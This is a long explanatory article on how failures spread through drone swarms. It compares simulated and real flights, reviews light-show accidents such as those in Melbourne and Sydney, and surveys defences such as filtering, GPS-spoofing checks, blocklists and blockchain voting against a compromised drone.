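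A swarm can behave differently in flight than in simulation, even when the simulator has been fitted to recorded flights. Verdoucq and colleagues fitted theirs this way for the ten-drone swarm they flew outdoors in April 2025. In simulation, the swarm was most sensitive at alignment strengths between 0.05 and 0.075, and the drones already flew nearly parallel at 0.1. In the outdoor flights, the swarm was most sensitive between 0.1 and 0.2. A designer who chose 0.1 because the simulated swarm was steady there would have put the real swarm at the edge of its most sensitive range.

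Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to their simplified model of how a drone responds to commands. Wind, delays and lost messages also made the real measurements noisier. The simulations were too optimistic about the settings needed for steady flight, but the intruder drone disrupted the group's alignment less in flight than in simulation.

Such differences matter for simulated crashes that depend on a close balance between attraction and avoidance, like those that Yao and colleagues found. On real drones, the same false position might not cause a crash, or a smaller error might cause one. Repeating the scenario with real aircraft, as Jung and colleagues did for three failures, can show whether a particular crash is possible.

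### Small groups, scripted faults and safety limits

Most of these groups are too small for a long cascade. Jung and colleagues' swarm had four drones, and the target-tracking team had three. Petráček and colleagues, who also used three drones in a photographed outdoor flight, observed in 2020 that most published methods for dense drone swarms had never been tested in real-world conditions.

Large differences in risk can also go unnoticed in small groups. Suppose the drones fly in a line, the first one fails, and each failure has a 90 per cent chance of bringing down the next drone. A line of four loses 2.4 of its other three drones on average. If the chance is 99 per cent, it loses 2.9, which would be hard to distinguish from 2.4 in a few trials. In a line of 30, the average losses would be 8.6 at 90 per cent and 25 at 99 per cent.

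Rare failures can also go unnoticed when there are few trials. A failure that occurs in a quarter of runs has about a 6 per cent chance of not appearing in ten runs. Researchers would need about 300 flights to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a hundred flights. At 15 minutes each, those flights would take 75 hours.

In most of these trials, the researchers also decided in advance which member would fail and how. A scripted fault makes the runs comparable, but a real one may worsen, disappear or return as the group reacts. An attacker could also change the false data during the flight, so scripted tests can underestimate the harm from a determined attacker. They can also overestimate the harm from a typical fault, because researchers often choose especially harmful faults, such as the failed motors in the e-puck trials.

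Safety measures further limit the failures that can occur in flight tests. The 2018 flights used extra spacing, and in the 2025 flights a separate control system kept the drones inside a permitted area. Operators have good reason to land the rest of a swarm as soon as one drone crashes, which would end the test before a second or third failure could follow. Bjerknes and Winfield could let their trials continue until the swarm escaped or stalled, because a slow wheeled robot that gets stuck does little damage.

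## What failures of real drone fleets show

Accidents in service involve much larger fleets than researchers usually test, and nobody chooses the fault in advance. The best-documented ones happened at light shows, in which hundreds of drones form pictures in the night sky. Five of them differ widely in how many drones came down and in who established the cause:

| Show | Drones flown | Drones lost | Reported cause | Source of the explanation |
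|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, October 2018 | 100 | 46 | GPS jamming | Organiser |
| Melbourne, July 2023 | 500 | 427 | Wind above the drones' limit | Official investigation, final report |
| Orlando, December 2024 | 498 | About 48 | Missing flight-path file and misaligned show | Official investigation, preliminary report |
| Durham, March 2025 | 540 | 1 | Wrong position estimate | Operator, software developers and manufacturer, in an official report |
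| Sydney, May 2026 | About 1,000 | 89 | Radio interference | Operator |

The large losses cannot be coincidences. If each drone had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing during a show, a fleet of 100 would lose ten or more only about once in 13 million shows. The failures could have had a shared cause, or a fault could have spread from one drone to others.

### Planned paths and falling drones

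Show drones have little coordination through which a fault could spread. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the Melbourne accident, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), describes how that fleet worked. Each drone flew independently through a list of timed waypoints, at times only about 1.5 metres from the next drone. It had no sensors for avoiding collisions and relied on every drone being in the right place at the right time. The pilot could send commands to one drone or to all of them, but the drones did not steer in response to each other.

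However, the drones in a show share equipment on the ground. In Melbourne, a fixed receiver supplied corrections that made the drones' satellite positioning accurate to centimetres instead of metres, and a Wi-Fi network carried the pilot's commands. A fault in either could disrupt the whole fleet without passing from drone to drone.

In *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows*, Park, Mok and Au (2026) warn that a falling drone in a dense formation can collide with its neighbours and start a chain of failures. They propose moving the other drones out of the way.

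By a rough calculation, one drone falling from the top of a fleet hovering in ten layers would bring down about five others on average, if the drones are 36 centimetres wide and 1.5 metres apart in each layer. A drone falling straight through a layer has about a 23 per cent chance of hitting another. If every drone it hits also falls, the number of falling drones grows by an average of 23 per cent per layer. With a spacing of 3 metres, the first drone would bring down fewer than one other on average.

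Such a chain of collisions moves mostly downwards and stops at the lowest layer, so it is unlikely to bring down a whole fleet. It does not depend on coordination, because a falling drone can hit a neighbour even if the two exchange no data.

Safety procedures can make collisions more likely. A drone that lands on the spot descends through the layers below, and one that returns to the launch site may cross other drones' paths. The ATSB notes that ordering the whole Melbourne fleet to return at once would probably have caused many collisions. Park and colleagues add that a base station cannot reliably predict a failing drone's path, even during a controlled descent.

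### Wind in Melbourne

The Melbourne fleet took off at 6.30 pm on 14 July 2023. Within 15 seconds, 45 drones had reported errors, and another 78 were out of position half a minute later. The fleet then moved out over the harbour automatically. Within another 30 seconds, more than half of the drones were reporting errors, and some from the upper layers had begun to drop into the lower ones. The pilot ordered the fleet to hold its position, but about a minute later the ground station had lost contact with almost 400 drones. Most of them came down in the water.

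The errors increased as the wind strengthened, although a spreading failure might have produced a similar increase. The drones could safely fly in winds of up to 8 metres per second. The wind speed on the pilot's screen reached that limit ten seconds after the launch command, then rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds as the fleet moved into the show area. Neither pilot knew that the screen displayed the wind speed. The manufacturer, Damoda, analysed the available logs and found motors at full power and drones tilted by up to 53°. Up to 397 drones reported being out of position at the same time. When the pilot ordered them to hold still, their motors could not provide enough lift, and they sank.

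The ATSB also considered whether someone had attacked the fleet. It ruled out GPS spoofing because the drones' positions on the pilot's screen matched security camera footage. Every command and change of flight mode it found had come from the pilot or the drones' own software. If an attacker had redirected the drones, they probably would not have reported position errors, because they would have been where their new instructions sent them.

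Most of the 427 losses were therefore common-cause failures, in which the wind would have brought down each drone even if it had been flying alone. Collisions may have brought down some drones that would otherwise have survived, but the ATSB does not say how many. In the ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), chief commissioner Angus Mitchell described drones colliding "as the errors cascaded". He meant that errors accumulated, since the investigation had traced them to the wind.

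### Radio interference in Hong Kong and Sydney

On 27 October 2018, 46 of the Hong Kong drones fell into Victoria Harbour, after the fleet had flown without trouble on two evenings. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Dozens of Drones Crash after GPS Jammed Causing HK$1M in Damages*, the organisers said "initial checks" had found that outside parties interfered with the GPS signals. McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang reported that a senior Tourism Board official put the damage at HK$1 million or more. They also quoted an expert who thought the jamming device must have been powerful, because the drones were far from land.

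The South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled* reports that an initial police investigation had ruled out hacking, according to Anthony Lau, the Tourism Board's executive director. On that evidence, the attacker, if there was one, blocked a signal that all the drones needed and did not take control of any of them. The newspaper's editorial said sabotage "would appear to be involved", but this was an opinion from the week after the accident.

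Jamming would make the loss of the 46 drones a common-cause failure. It could also explain why 54 drones survived, since the signal can be stronger in some places than others. But this explanation comes from the organisers, and apparently no accident report or flight logs have been published, so nobody outside the investigation can check whether all 46 drones lost GPS or whether some fell because others hit them.

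Interference can occur without an attacker. The Hong Kong authorities cancelled two drone shows around National Day in 2024 because of ionospheric scintillation, a disturbance in the upper atmosphere caused mainly by solar storms (Mao and Liu, 2024, *National Day fireworks light up Victoria Harbour, but drone show cancelled again*). The disturbance could have affected the whole fleet, but it did no damage because the drones never took off.

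Drones failed early in a show over Cockle Bay, Sydney, on 25 May 2026. The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026) reported that 83 crashed into the harbour and six landed on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge. The operator, Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency", according to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. Some drones' positioning became less accurate, so they began emergency landings. Any that reached the edge of the permitted area switched off their motors and fell.

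In a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, Skymagic said that its pilots had stopped the fleet in mid-air, assessed the problem and then sent the unaffected drones home.

If Skymagic's account is correct, the interference affected many drones separately, and each followed its own safety rule. A drone begins to land once the uncertainty in its position passes a threshold, so dozens of drones with the same software can start landing within seconds of each other without reacting to one another. The number lost also depends on the safety rules, because switching a drone off at the boundary protects spectators but destroys the drone.

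Others described the accident as a cascade. A harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* saw drones drop on the southern side of the bay, followed by "a cascading failure". Nelson (2026) used the same phrase in *Earth-Bound*, an aviation magazine article published a week after the accident. But drones would also fall one after another if the interference began on one side of the bay or was stronger there.

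Flight logs could distinguish the two explanations. If interference was the common cause, each lost drone's position estimate should have become unreliable before another drone came near it. A drone brought down only by a collision should have had an accurate estimate until the impact. ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year. No findings appear to have been published by early October, so the explanation still comes from Skymagic, which had said it was investigating "all possibilities".

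### A missing file in Orlando and a bad sensor estimate in Durham

The Orlando accident on 21 December 2024 began with errors on the ground, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. About five drones did not accept the launch data, so the crew restarted the fleet shortly before the show and removed two drones that still had faults. The layers of drones then rose unevenly. The drones had not received the file with their final flight paths, and the show was rotated by 7° from its intended position.

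Drones collided as they moved into the first picture. Several fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The rotation had moved the boundary of the permitted area too close to the audience, and the crew had set its safety fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

The missing file, or perhaps a mismatch between the launch grid and the rotated show, is a more likely cause of the collisions than the rotation alone, which would not explain them. A drone 50 metres from the centre would move about 6 metres, but all the drones would turn through the same angle, so the distances between them would not change. The preliminary report does not give a probable cause.

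In either case, the fleet started with wrong data, and no single drone's fault set off the accident. The failure may have spread by collision, with some drones falling only because others hit them. The operator recovered about 42 of the affected drones, the police recovered one, and another five probably fell into the lake. The pilot decided that letting the other 450 or so continue was safer than trying to stop them, and they finished the show and landed safely.

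Those drones could continue because they did not react to the ones that had gone astray. In a swarm like the one Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew, drones near the collisions would have moved away. That might have saved some of them, but it could also have caused others to hit their neighbours.

The accident in Durham, England, comes closest to the case of a single compromised drone. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) reports that one drone in a fleet of 540 wrongly calculated that it was descending and increased its thrust to compensate. It climbed out of the formation to 196 metres and left the permitted area. Its motors then cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the safety zone. The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had disrupted the drone's position and height estimates.

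The drone was flying in a formation only about 50 metres across, but the AAIB's summary mentions no effect on the other 539 drones. The Durham fleet shows how a fault can stay confined to one drone when the others do not use its data, but it does not show how well a coordinated swarm would have handled the fault.

### Military groups

Some military drones depend on one another. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times in March 2026, describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which determines its place in a queue. The first attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next, and so on. If the second detects that the first has missed, it takes over that target.

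A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up a place in the queue and cause the drones behind it to do the same. For example, if the third of five drones loses sight of the second, it might go to the second target. The fourth and fifth might then move up as well, so that two drones go to the second target and none to the fifth. The error would have passed from the third drone to the fourth and then to the fifth, as in a cascade.

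However, the article describes a risk and does not report that this has happened, and it gives no source. The mistake would start when one drone lost sight of another, not when a drone sent false data, and it would send drones to the wrong targets without necessarily making them crash. The account is a useful example of a deployed design in which an error could travel along a line, but it does not show how often that happens or how far the error gets.

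The groups of cooperating drones reported from Ukraine are small. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers under a single operator. The scout finds the target, and the bombers attack it automatically. The company says it has tested up to 25 drones together. Drones using Pasika, another Ukrainian system, fly to an area on their own and circle there, communicating by radio, until an operator assigns targets.

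A false target from the scout could mislead both bombers, but each would receive the error directly from the scout, so it would spread only one step. A cascade in a group of three would require one bomber's failure to cause the other's, and the article does not say whether the bombers react to each other.

Other systems redistribute work when a drone disappears. The Straits Times reports that Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion, makes another drone take over a lost drone's target. The article does not explain whether the software would also detect a drone that keeps transmitting but fails to do its job.

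A large attack does not necessarily involve a large swarm, because hundreds of drones with separate pilots can attack the same area without sharing any data. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on 13 March 2026, but the article on these strikes says only that swarms "may have played a role". Some Ukrainian analysts expected mature swarms of tens of drones to be two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that connect the drones are hard to expand.

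### What the incident record leaves out

Armed forces have good reason to keep failures secret, because a published weakness could help an enemy. Combat losses are also hard to interpret without detailed logs. If three cooperating drones disappear over a battlefield, the cause could be jamming, gunfire or bad data from one of them. Even basic information may be missing. Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, but according to The Straits Times, it is unclear how the drones communicated.

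Civil investigations can lack data too. In Melbourne, divers recovered only 236 of the 427 drones that fell into the water, and the manufacturer analysed flight logs only from drones that had stayed dry. The operator recorded the ground station's screen, but another window covered the map once the fleet began to move into the show area. The comparison of the map with camera footage, which ruled out spoofing, therefore could not cover the later part of the flight. The wind measurements, remaining logs and footage still supported one explanation. If a failure spread through several drones, however, a missing log could hide the link between two of them.

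The companies that hold the evidence may also have an interest in how people interpret it. Outside interference is less embarrassing for an operator than poor preparation, and a manufacturer may prefer to blame the pilot. Skymagic said its system and crew had reacted "appropriately and safely" in Sydney, and the festival said that, as far as it knew, no drones had landed outside the safety zone. The harbour worker said some had strayed well outside their flying area and fallen within metres of people. These accounts may not conflict, because a drone can leave its flight path and still land inside the safety zone, but only an independent investigation can establish where each drone fell.

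Early accounts can also be too vague to identify a cause. A briefing released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure said the Melbourne drones came down after "technical issues". The ATSB's final report, published two years after the accident, identified the wind, the crew's failure to use a test drone and the lack of an automatic wind warning. Park and colleagues list further mass failures in Taiwan, the United States and Vietnam, and note that the causes of some remain unknown.

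Nobody publishes a count of all the flights that went well, so five accidents could mean a rate of one in 200 shows or one in 20,000. To estimate how often a fault spreads, researchers would need to count the flights in which one drone was faulty, including those in which the fault harmed no other drone. Such flights attract little attention, and the Durham case might not have become public if the drone had fallen inside the safety zone. The public record therefore probably overrepresents mass failures relative to faults that stayed with one drone.

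None of these accidents is known to have been a multi-step cascade from one compromised drone, and no other public case appears to be either. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that coordinated swarms are safe from cascades. Most of the public accidents involve show fleets, which lack the coordination that a cascade needs. The military groups that do coordinate have mostly been small, and their operators publish little about the groups' failures.

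## Designs that contain a compromised drone

A compromised drone can harm the others through false reports, bad flying, malicious code or a collision. Each defence blocks only some of these. Most published tests cover one defence at a time, in a simulator or on slow ground robots, so they provide little evidence of how combined defences would work in flight.

### Filtering on moving robots

The W-MSR filter discards the most extreme neighbour values before averaging, which stops a false heading or meeting point from pulling the group off course. Its guarantee depends on a robust network, and a swarm can lose that robustness as it moves. *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams* (Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues, 2017) presents a flocking controller that maintains it.

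Checking robustness directly takes too long in flight. The controller instead uses algebraic connectivity, λ₂, a number that a computer can quickly calculate from the network's links. Saulnier and colleagues show that the filter can withstand F bad robots if

λ₂ > 4F

When every robot is linked to every other, λ₂ equals the number of robots. A fully connected swarm of ten drones could therefore withstand two bad ones, since 10 is greater than 8. This rule is cautious, because under LeBlanc and colleagues' exact condition the same swarm could withstand four drones that broadcast false values.

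When λ₂ is below a threshold, the robots stop following the agreed direction and move only to improve their connections. Just above the threshold, they follow the direction while also improving their connections, and well above it they only follow the direction. A swarm that has spread out to search an area would have to interrupt the search and close up.

Saulnier and colleagues tested the controller in simulation. They assumed that bad robots lie in their messages but fly normally, because other robots can easily detect bad flying. *Modular Robot Formation and Routing for Resilient Consensus* reduces the radio range that filtering requires by moving robots around closed loops, so that they periodically come into radio contact. Its tests were also simulations.

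Less evidence comes from real machines. An abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online research library, describes hardware experiments with a controller that strengthens only the vulnerable parts of a network. The reported drawback is deviations of 9.90 and 15.14 per cent from the desired formation, compared with a strategy that strengthens the whole network. Flight tests of filtering with a compromised drone appear to be rare.

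In these experiments, as in the theory, a filter can fail when the swarm has more bad members than the filter is set to reject. In *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), a filter set to reject one bad robot did so, and the others met in a safe place. When there were two bad robots, the filter rejected only one, and the others followed the second out of the safe zone.

A single attacker can exceed the limit by posing as several members. In a *Crowd Vetting* (2020) simulation, two false members overwhelmed a network that could withstand one. *Crowd Vetting* proposes that the robots work together to identify false members before they apply the filter. REACT Lab's *Resilience in Multi-Robot Coordination* describes a related approach that uses Wi-Fi signals as a sensor to check the information robots send.

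### Agreement on a false position

Yao and colleagues argue that many defences for robot groups do not address GPS spoofing. They say Byzantine consensus methods, including blocklists and blockchains, deal with members that behave inconsistently, for example by sending different positions to different neighbours. In a GPS spoofing attack, the deceived drone sends the same false position to every other drone, so the swarm already agrees on it.

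The objection is correct for any defence that only compares messages. Filtering positions would not help much either, because a drone in the middle of a swarm can misreport its position by 10 metres without producing an extreme value.

However, the objection does not apply to every use of blocklists and blockchains. If a group is estimating something that every member can measure, such as the location of a target, these defences can use the honest members' measurements to expose a false report. A drone's own position is harder to check because normally only that drone measures it. In that case, a defence needs another measurement of the drone's position from a source that the false signal does not affect.

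### Checking reports against measurements

Yao and colleagues recommend comparing a drone's GPS position with readings from its other sensors. The check has to be fast, because they found that a position error lasting only a second can cause a collision.

A drone may not be able to detect the error alone. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can introduce it gradually, and that defences on single drones often fail against this. They propose a check that uses the whole swarm:

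1. Each drone measures its distance to others that it has a clear line of sight to.
2. It compares each measurement with the distance implied by the two reported GPS positions.
3. Software converts the discrepancies into a probability that a drone's GPS is false.
4. If the probability is high, trusted neighbours act as reference points, and the software calculates the position that best fits their measured distances.
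5. The software combines this result with the original GPS position, giving each a weight.

This stops a false position from affecting a neighbour's steering, which answers the objection. The deceived drone can also stay in the swarm, because the others correct its position.

The check uses time, energy and computing power, so Wang and colleagues let each drone adjust how many neighbours it works with. They also warn about free riders, drones that save their own resources by benefiting from the check without contributing to it. Small errors can still go undetected. Their model assumes the attacker chooses the size of the error by weighing the harm it does against the risk of detection.

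A swarm can also fly without position reports. Petráček and colleagues flew drones that exchanged no messages and instead used onboard cameras to measure the relative positions of their neighbours' ultraviolet lamps. The lamps blink at different frequencies so that the cameras can tell the drones apart.

The design prevents a compromised drone from sending false reports, but the drone can still fly badly. A drone whose lamps fail may disappear from its neighbours' view. Drones in such a swarm can warn each other about hazards beyond the range of their cameras only through their movements. Petráček and colleagues tested only healthy drones. They suggest the system could serve as a backup when radio contact fails. The same cameras could also check position reports in a swarm that normally uses radio.

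### Accusations and blocklists

A swarm can ignore a compromised member instead of correcting its data. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system in which robots accuse each other and then calculate which members to ignore. The system blocks false data without requiring the designer to guess the number of compromised robots beforehand.

A robot issues a signed accusation when another robot's claim conflicts with its own observations, for example when it reaches the reported location of a target and finds nothing there. The other robots pass the accusation on until all of them have it.

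If honest robots never accuse each other, every accusation involves at least one bad robot. That robot may be the accuser or the accused, since a bad robot can falsely accuse an honest one. Each robot therefore looks for the largest possible set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, and blocks both robots in each accusation.

In the paper's example, two of the seven robots, 1 and 6, are bad. Robot 3 accuses both, robot 0 accuses robot 1, and robot 5 accuses robot 6. The largest set has two pairs, such as 3 with 6 and 0 with 1. The swarm blocks these four robots and continues to trust robots 2, 4 and 5. Robots 0 and 3 are honest and can still follow the target and pass on messages, but the others ignore their sightings.

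The method blocks each accuser together with the robot it accuses. Each pair contains at least one bad robot, so the method never blocks more honest robots than bad ones. It blocks every bad robot if each can be paired with a different honest accuser. An honest accuser may therefore be blocked even though its accusation was correct.

Wardega and colleagues simulated 200 honest and 100 bad robots tracking a moving target. The paper gives both 200 and 400 time steps as the time needed to block all the bad robots. After that, the honest robots tracked the target with almost no error. By the pairing rule, the swarm must also have blocked 100 of the 200 honest robots.

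W-MSR did poorly in the same task. With its filter set to tolerate 100 bad robots, information about the target's movements could not spread, because more than 100 honest robots would have had to see the target at the same time. With the filter set to tolerate 15, part of the swarm tracked the target, but the bad robots kept misleading other robots.

The blocklist lets one honest robot's sighting spread through the whole swarm, but a false sighting can spread the same way until enough robots have made accusations. In a clock-synchronisation test, false messages repeatedly pushed the robots' clocks 1,000 time steps ahead before the swarm had blocked all the bad robots. A swarm can recover from a temporary error in target tracking or timekeeping, but it cannot undo a drone's collision with a wall.

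A third test resembles the spoofing problem. Some robots with known positions acted as reference points for others, while bad robots broadcast false positions. Robots accused any member whose message arrived sooner than a signal could have travelled from the claimed position. The swarm soon blocked the bad robots, even though each could have sent the same false position to everyone. Blocklists can therefore overcome Yao and colleagues' objection when the accusations rest on physical evidence.

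This rule would be too weak for most drone swarms. The simulated robots had a radio range of 4 metres, so a message received directly could not have come from a claimed position 10 metres away. With a range of 100 metres, a claimed position that was wrong by 10 metres would usually look plausible. Wardega and colleagues suggest that robots able to measure distances could make further kinds of accusation.

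They also assume that accusations by honest robots are always correct, and leave mistaken ones to future work. This matters for drones because a deceived drone, or a healthy one with a dirty camera, may mistakenly accuse its neighbours.

### Tokens and votes

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), sending bad data costs a robot digital tokens. The robots keep a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to falsify because they each store a copy and agree on additions. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, manages the supply of tokens.

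Each robot spends tokens to submit an estimate. The contract awards tokens for estimates close to the swarm's and none for those it rejects as outliers. All robots also receive a basic income of tokens, but at longer and longer intervals. A robot that keeps submitting bad estimates eventually has too few tokens to submit more.

Strobel and colleagues tested one such design with up to 24 wheeled robots that estimated what share of a floor was white. The correct answer was 25 per cent, and bad robots always reported zero. With nine bad robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. If every robot's estimate had counted equally, nine reports of zero would have lowered the result by about 9.4 points. The researchers ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation, with similar results. Swarms with more bad robots took longer to reach a result.

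In a later test, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026, *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*) simulated bad robots whose estimates were always slightly too low but within the contract's published limit. The contract accepted these estimates, which gradually pulled the swarm's estimate towards zero. W-MSR also lets through false values that are not extreme.

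Zakir and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot uses its own private test to list suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. A new robot must contribute a set number of valid estimates before it can vote.

The waiting period made a large difference when the researchers repeatedly added bad robots to a healthy swarm of 12. With a minimum of ten estimates, the share of bad robots rose to 80 per cent but fell below 33 per cent by the end. With a minimum of one, the bad robots soon had votes and expelled so many honest members that the blockchain could stall, which prevented further removals. Four runs with eight real robots, one run for each setting, followed a similar pattern to the simulations.

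The voters also expelled honest robots by mistake. One test treated nearly identical estimates from three or more robots as a sign of collusion. Honest robots also report similar values when they are close to the right answer, so a stricter test for collusion can expel robots whose estimates are accurate.

These schemes limit how much false data can affect shared estimates. They do not resolve the objection when the data is a drone's own position, unless neighbours measure that position and submit their results. They are also slow. Zakir and colleagues' robots normally looked for suspects about every eight minutes, whereas a drone may have less than a second to avoid a collision.

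Wang and colleagues propose judging drones by their behaviour. A swarm manager mixes test tasks, such as flying quickly to a given point, with real ones, and measures how long each drone takes and how accurately it arrives. Neighbouring drones add their own trust scores. A drone gains trust by behaving well, but that trust fades with time, and bad behaviour brings an extra penalty.

A worn motor or a headwind could make an uncompromised drone fail such a test. A drone with a false GPS position would arrive at the wrong place but report that it had arrived at the right one. The test exposes this error only if the manager or another drone independently measures where the drone arrived.

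### Two designs on a ten-drone swarm

How a swarm responds to a false position matters as much as detecting it, as an invented example shows. Ten drones, numbered 1 to 10, hover in a row 12 metres apart. They use the repulsion rule from the first section, in which a neighbour r metres away produces a push of 0.1 × (20 − r) metres per second. Virtual walls hold the two ends in place, and the pushes on each drone cancel.

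A false GPS signal then makes drone 5 appear 8 metres closer to drone 6 than it really is. Drone 6 calculates a gap of 4 metres and moves away at 0.8 metres per second. Drone 5 uses the same false position and moves towards drone 4 at 2 metres per second. The row settles when the reported positions are evenly spaced again, but by then drone 5 is actually only 4 metres from drone 4.

Suppose each drone can measure its distance to neighbours within 20 metres, and raises an alarm if the measurement differs by more than 5 metres from the distance implied by the reports. When the false signal starts, drones 4 and 6 both measure 12 metres to drone 5, but the reports imply 20 and 4 metres, so both raise an alarm. Drone 5 finds the same discrepancies and treats drones 4 and 6 as suspect.

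With a blocklist, the accusations form two pairs, 4 with 5 and 5 with 6. Both pairs include drone 5, so the software can choose only one, say 4 with 5. The swarm ignores both drones' reports from then on. If the drones rely only on reports to avoid each other, drone 5 no longer pushes drone 6 away, so the push from drone 7 moves drone 6 towards drone 5. Drone 3 moves towards drone 4 for the same reason.

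Position correction uses the measured distances from drones 4 and 6 to place drone 5 midway between them. The pushes return to normal, and no drone needs to move.

| | No protection | Blocklist | Position correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones whose reports count | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| First movement of drone 6 | 0.8 m/s away from drone 5 | 0.8 m/s towards drone 5 | None |
| First movement of drone 3 | None | 0.8 m/s towards drone 4 | None |

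Correction is better for this fault because drone 5's software is not compromised and can use the corrected position. If an attacker controlled the software, the drone could also send false target sightings or ignore the correction, so blocking its data would be safer. The other drones would still need a way to avoid drone 5.

Both designs miss some errors. A 5-metre error does not exceed the alarm limit, but it changes the push on drone 6 by 0.5 metres per second. An 8-metre error at right angles to the row also goes undetected, because it makes the implied distance to each neighbour 14.4 metres, only 2.4 metres more than the measured distance. A second row of drones in front or behind would make that error easier to detect.

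The blocklist can also fail if the false signal reaches several drones. If it shifts drones 4, 5 and 6 by the same 8 metres, the distances between them look correct, and the only discrepancies are between 3 and 4 and between 6 and 7. The software blocks those four drones and leaves drone 5 unblocked. Position correction could start from the drones at either end, but this would require assuming that the larger group of seven was right.

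If the signal shifts all ten drones equally, the distances between them still look right and the drones keep apart, but each one is 8 metres from its position on its map. Detecting this requires a sensor that observes the surroundings, such as a camera.

### Putting collision avoidance first

A safety layer could have protected drones 3 and 6 after the swarm blocked their neighbours. This separate part of the software stops misleading messages from causing crashes. It checks each flight command and changes any that might cause a collision, even if the drone then falls behind or leaves the group.

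Putting avoidance above formation is not enough by itself to prevent collisions. The Olfati-Saber algorithm that Yao and colleagues tested does this, yet healthy drones still hit each other. In one scenario, a drone flew into another that was trapped in front of an obstacle.

Yao and colleagues attribute this trap to a known limitation of methods that add up attractive and repulsive forces, which can cancel out and leave a drone stuck. A stricter safety layer would set a limit instead of adding another force, for example by rejecting any command that left a drone too little room to stop. Control barrier functions, which some of the filtering controllers use to keep networks robust, can also enforce such limits.

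The room a drone needs to stop depends on how quickly it learns about a hazard. At 5 metres per second, a drone that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 3.1 metres. If the warning comes by radio and is a second late, the drone travels another 5 metres before braking and needs 8.1 metres. With an onboard sensor that reacts in a tenth of a second, it needs 3.6 metres. Using an onboard sensor also addresses the objection about false agreement, because the sensor detects the aircraft directly rather than relying on its reported position.

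Even this layer cannot guarantee safety if another aircraft flies into a stopped drone. It also protects only against crashes, so a compromised drone could still lead the group to the wrong place without bringing it near an obstacle.

More caution can make a swarm less useful. Jung and colleagues found that stronger obstacle avoidance reduced crashes but left more groups stuck. A compromised drone might exploit this by hovering in a narrow passage, since the others would stop safely behind it and stay there.

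### Cutting links and dividing the network

Isolating a compromised drone stops the failure from spreading through the radio network. Isolation works best against malicious code, and the CONCORDIA work found that it can greatly reduce losses if it happens early enough. It works less well against steering errors, because the isolated drone is still flying among its neighbours.

A swarm has to find a compromised relay before it can isolate it. *DRUID* (Farina, Salvato and colleagues, 2026) addresses relays that change some of the messages they pass on. The sender divides a message into pieces and sends them by separate routes. The receiver can tell on which route a piece was changed, but not which drone changed it.

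The sender then sends test messages that join the suspect route at different points. If a message arrives intact, the drones it passed through on that route are probably sound. Each well-placed test halves the number of suspects, so three tests could find one drone among eight. If no suitable links connect to the route, the system moves some trusted drones closer to it and tries again.

Farina and colleagues tested the method on 178,731 simulated networks and identified the compromised drone in 97 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for an earlier method. Moving the drones generally took a few seconds. The method assumes that exactly one drone is compromised and that the swarm is otherwise stationary, as when drones hover to provide radio coverage. Under these assumptions, it never flags an uncompromised drone. It would not detect a spoofed drone, because a spoofed drone passes on messages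 unchanged.

Designers can also divide the network before an attack. International Fire and Safety Journal's *Firefighting UAV swarm study outlines AI inspection and cyber defence approach* describes a 2026 proposal by Ahad Alotaibi and Abdullah Alrasheedi for a swarm of six drones. Five do different jobs, such as measuring heat or carrying supplies, and belong to smaller networks based on their roles. Rules control which messages can pass between these networks. The researchers reported that fewer attacks succeeded when a simulated computer network was divided than when it was undivided.

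The sixth drone commands the swarm, connects it to the ground station, and photographs the other drones every two minutes, or every 30 seconds near a fire. Image-recognition software checks the photographs for defects such as exposed wiring or damaged landing gear, and alerts the ground station if its confidence is above 80 per cent.

Photographs can reveal physical damage but not a false GPS position or malicious code. The commander is also a new weak point. An attacker who controlled it could hide real defects and make healthy drones appear damaged. If the commander crashed, the swarm could lose its inspections and its main connection to the ground. Two inspectors that checked each other would reduce this dependence but require another drone. Wang and colleagues' swarm manager poses a similar risk because it decides which members to trust.

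Dividing a swarm can also make each part easier to mislead. If ten drones split into two groups of five that do not share steering data, an error in one drone can directly mislead four others instead of nine. But ten fully connected drones using the W-MSR filter can withstand up to four members that broadcast false values, while a group of five can withstand only two. The two groups must still avoid each other, so they need either some shared data or sensors that work without it.

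### Spacing and evacuation

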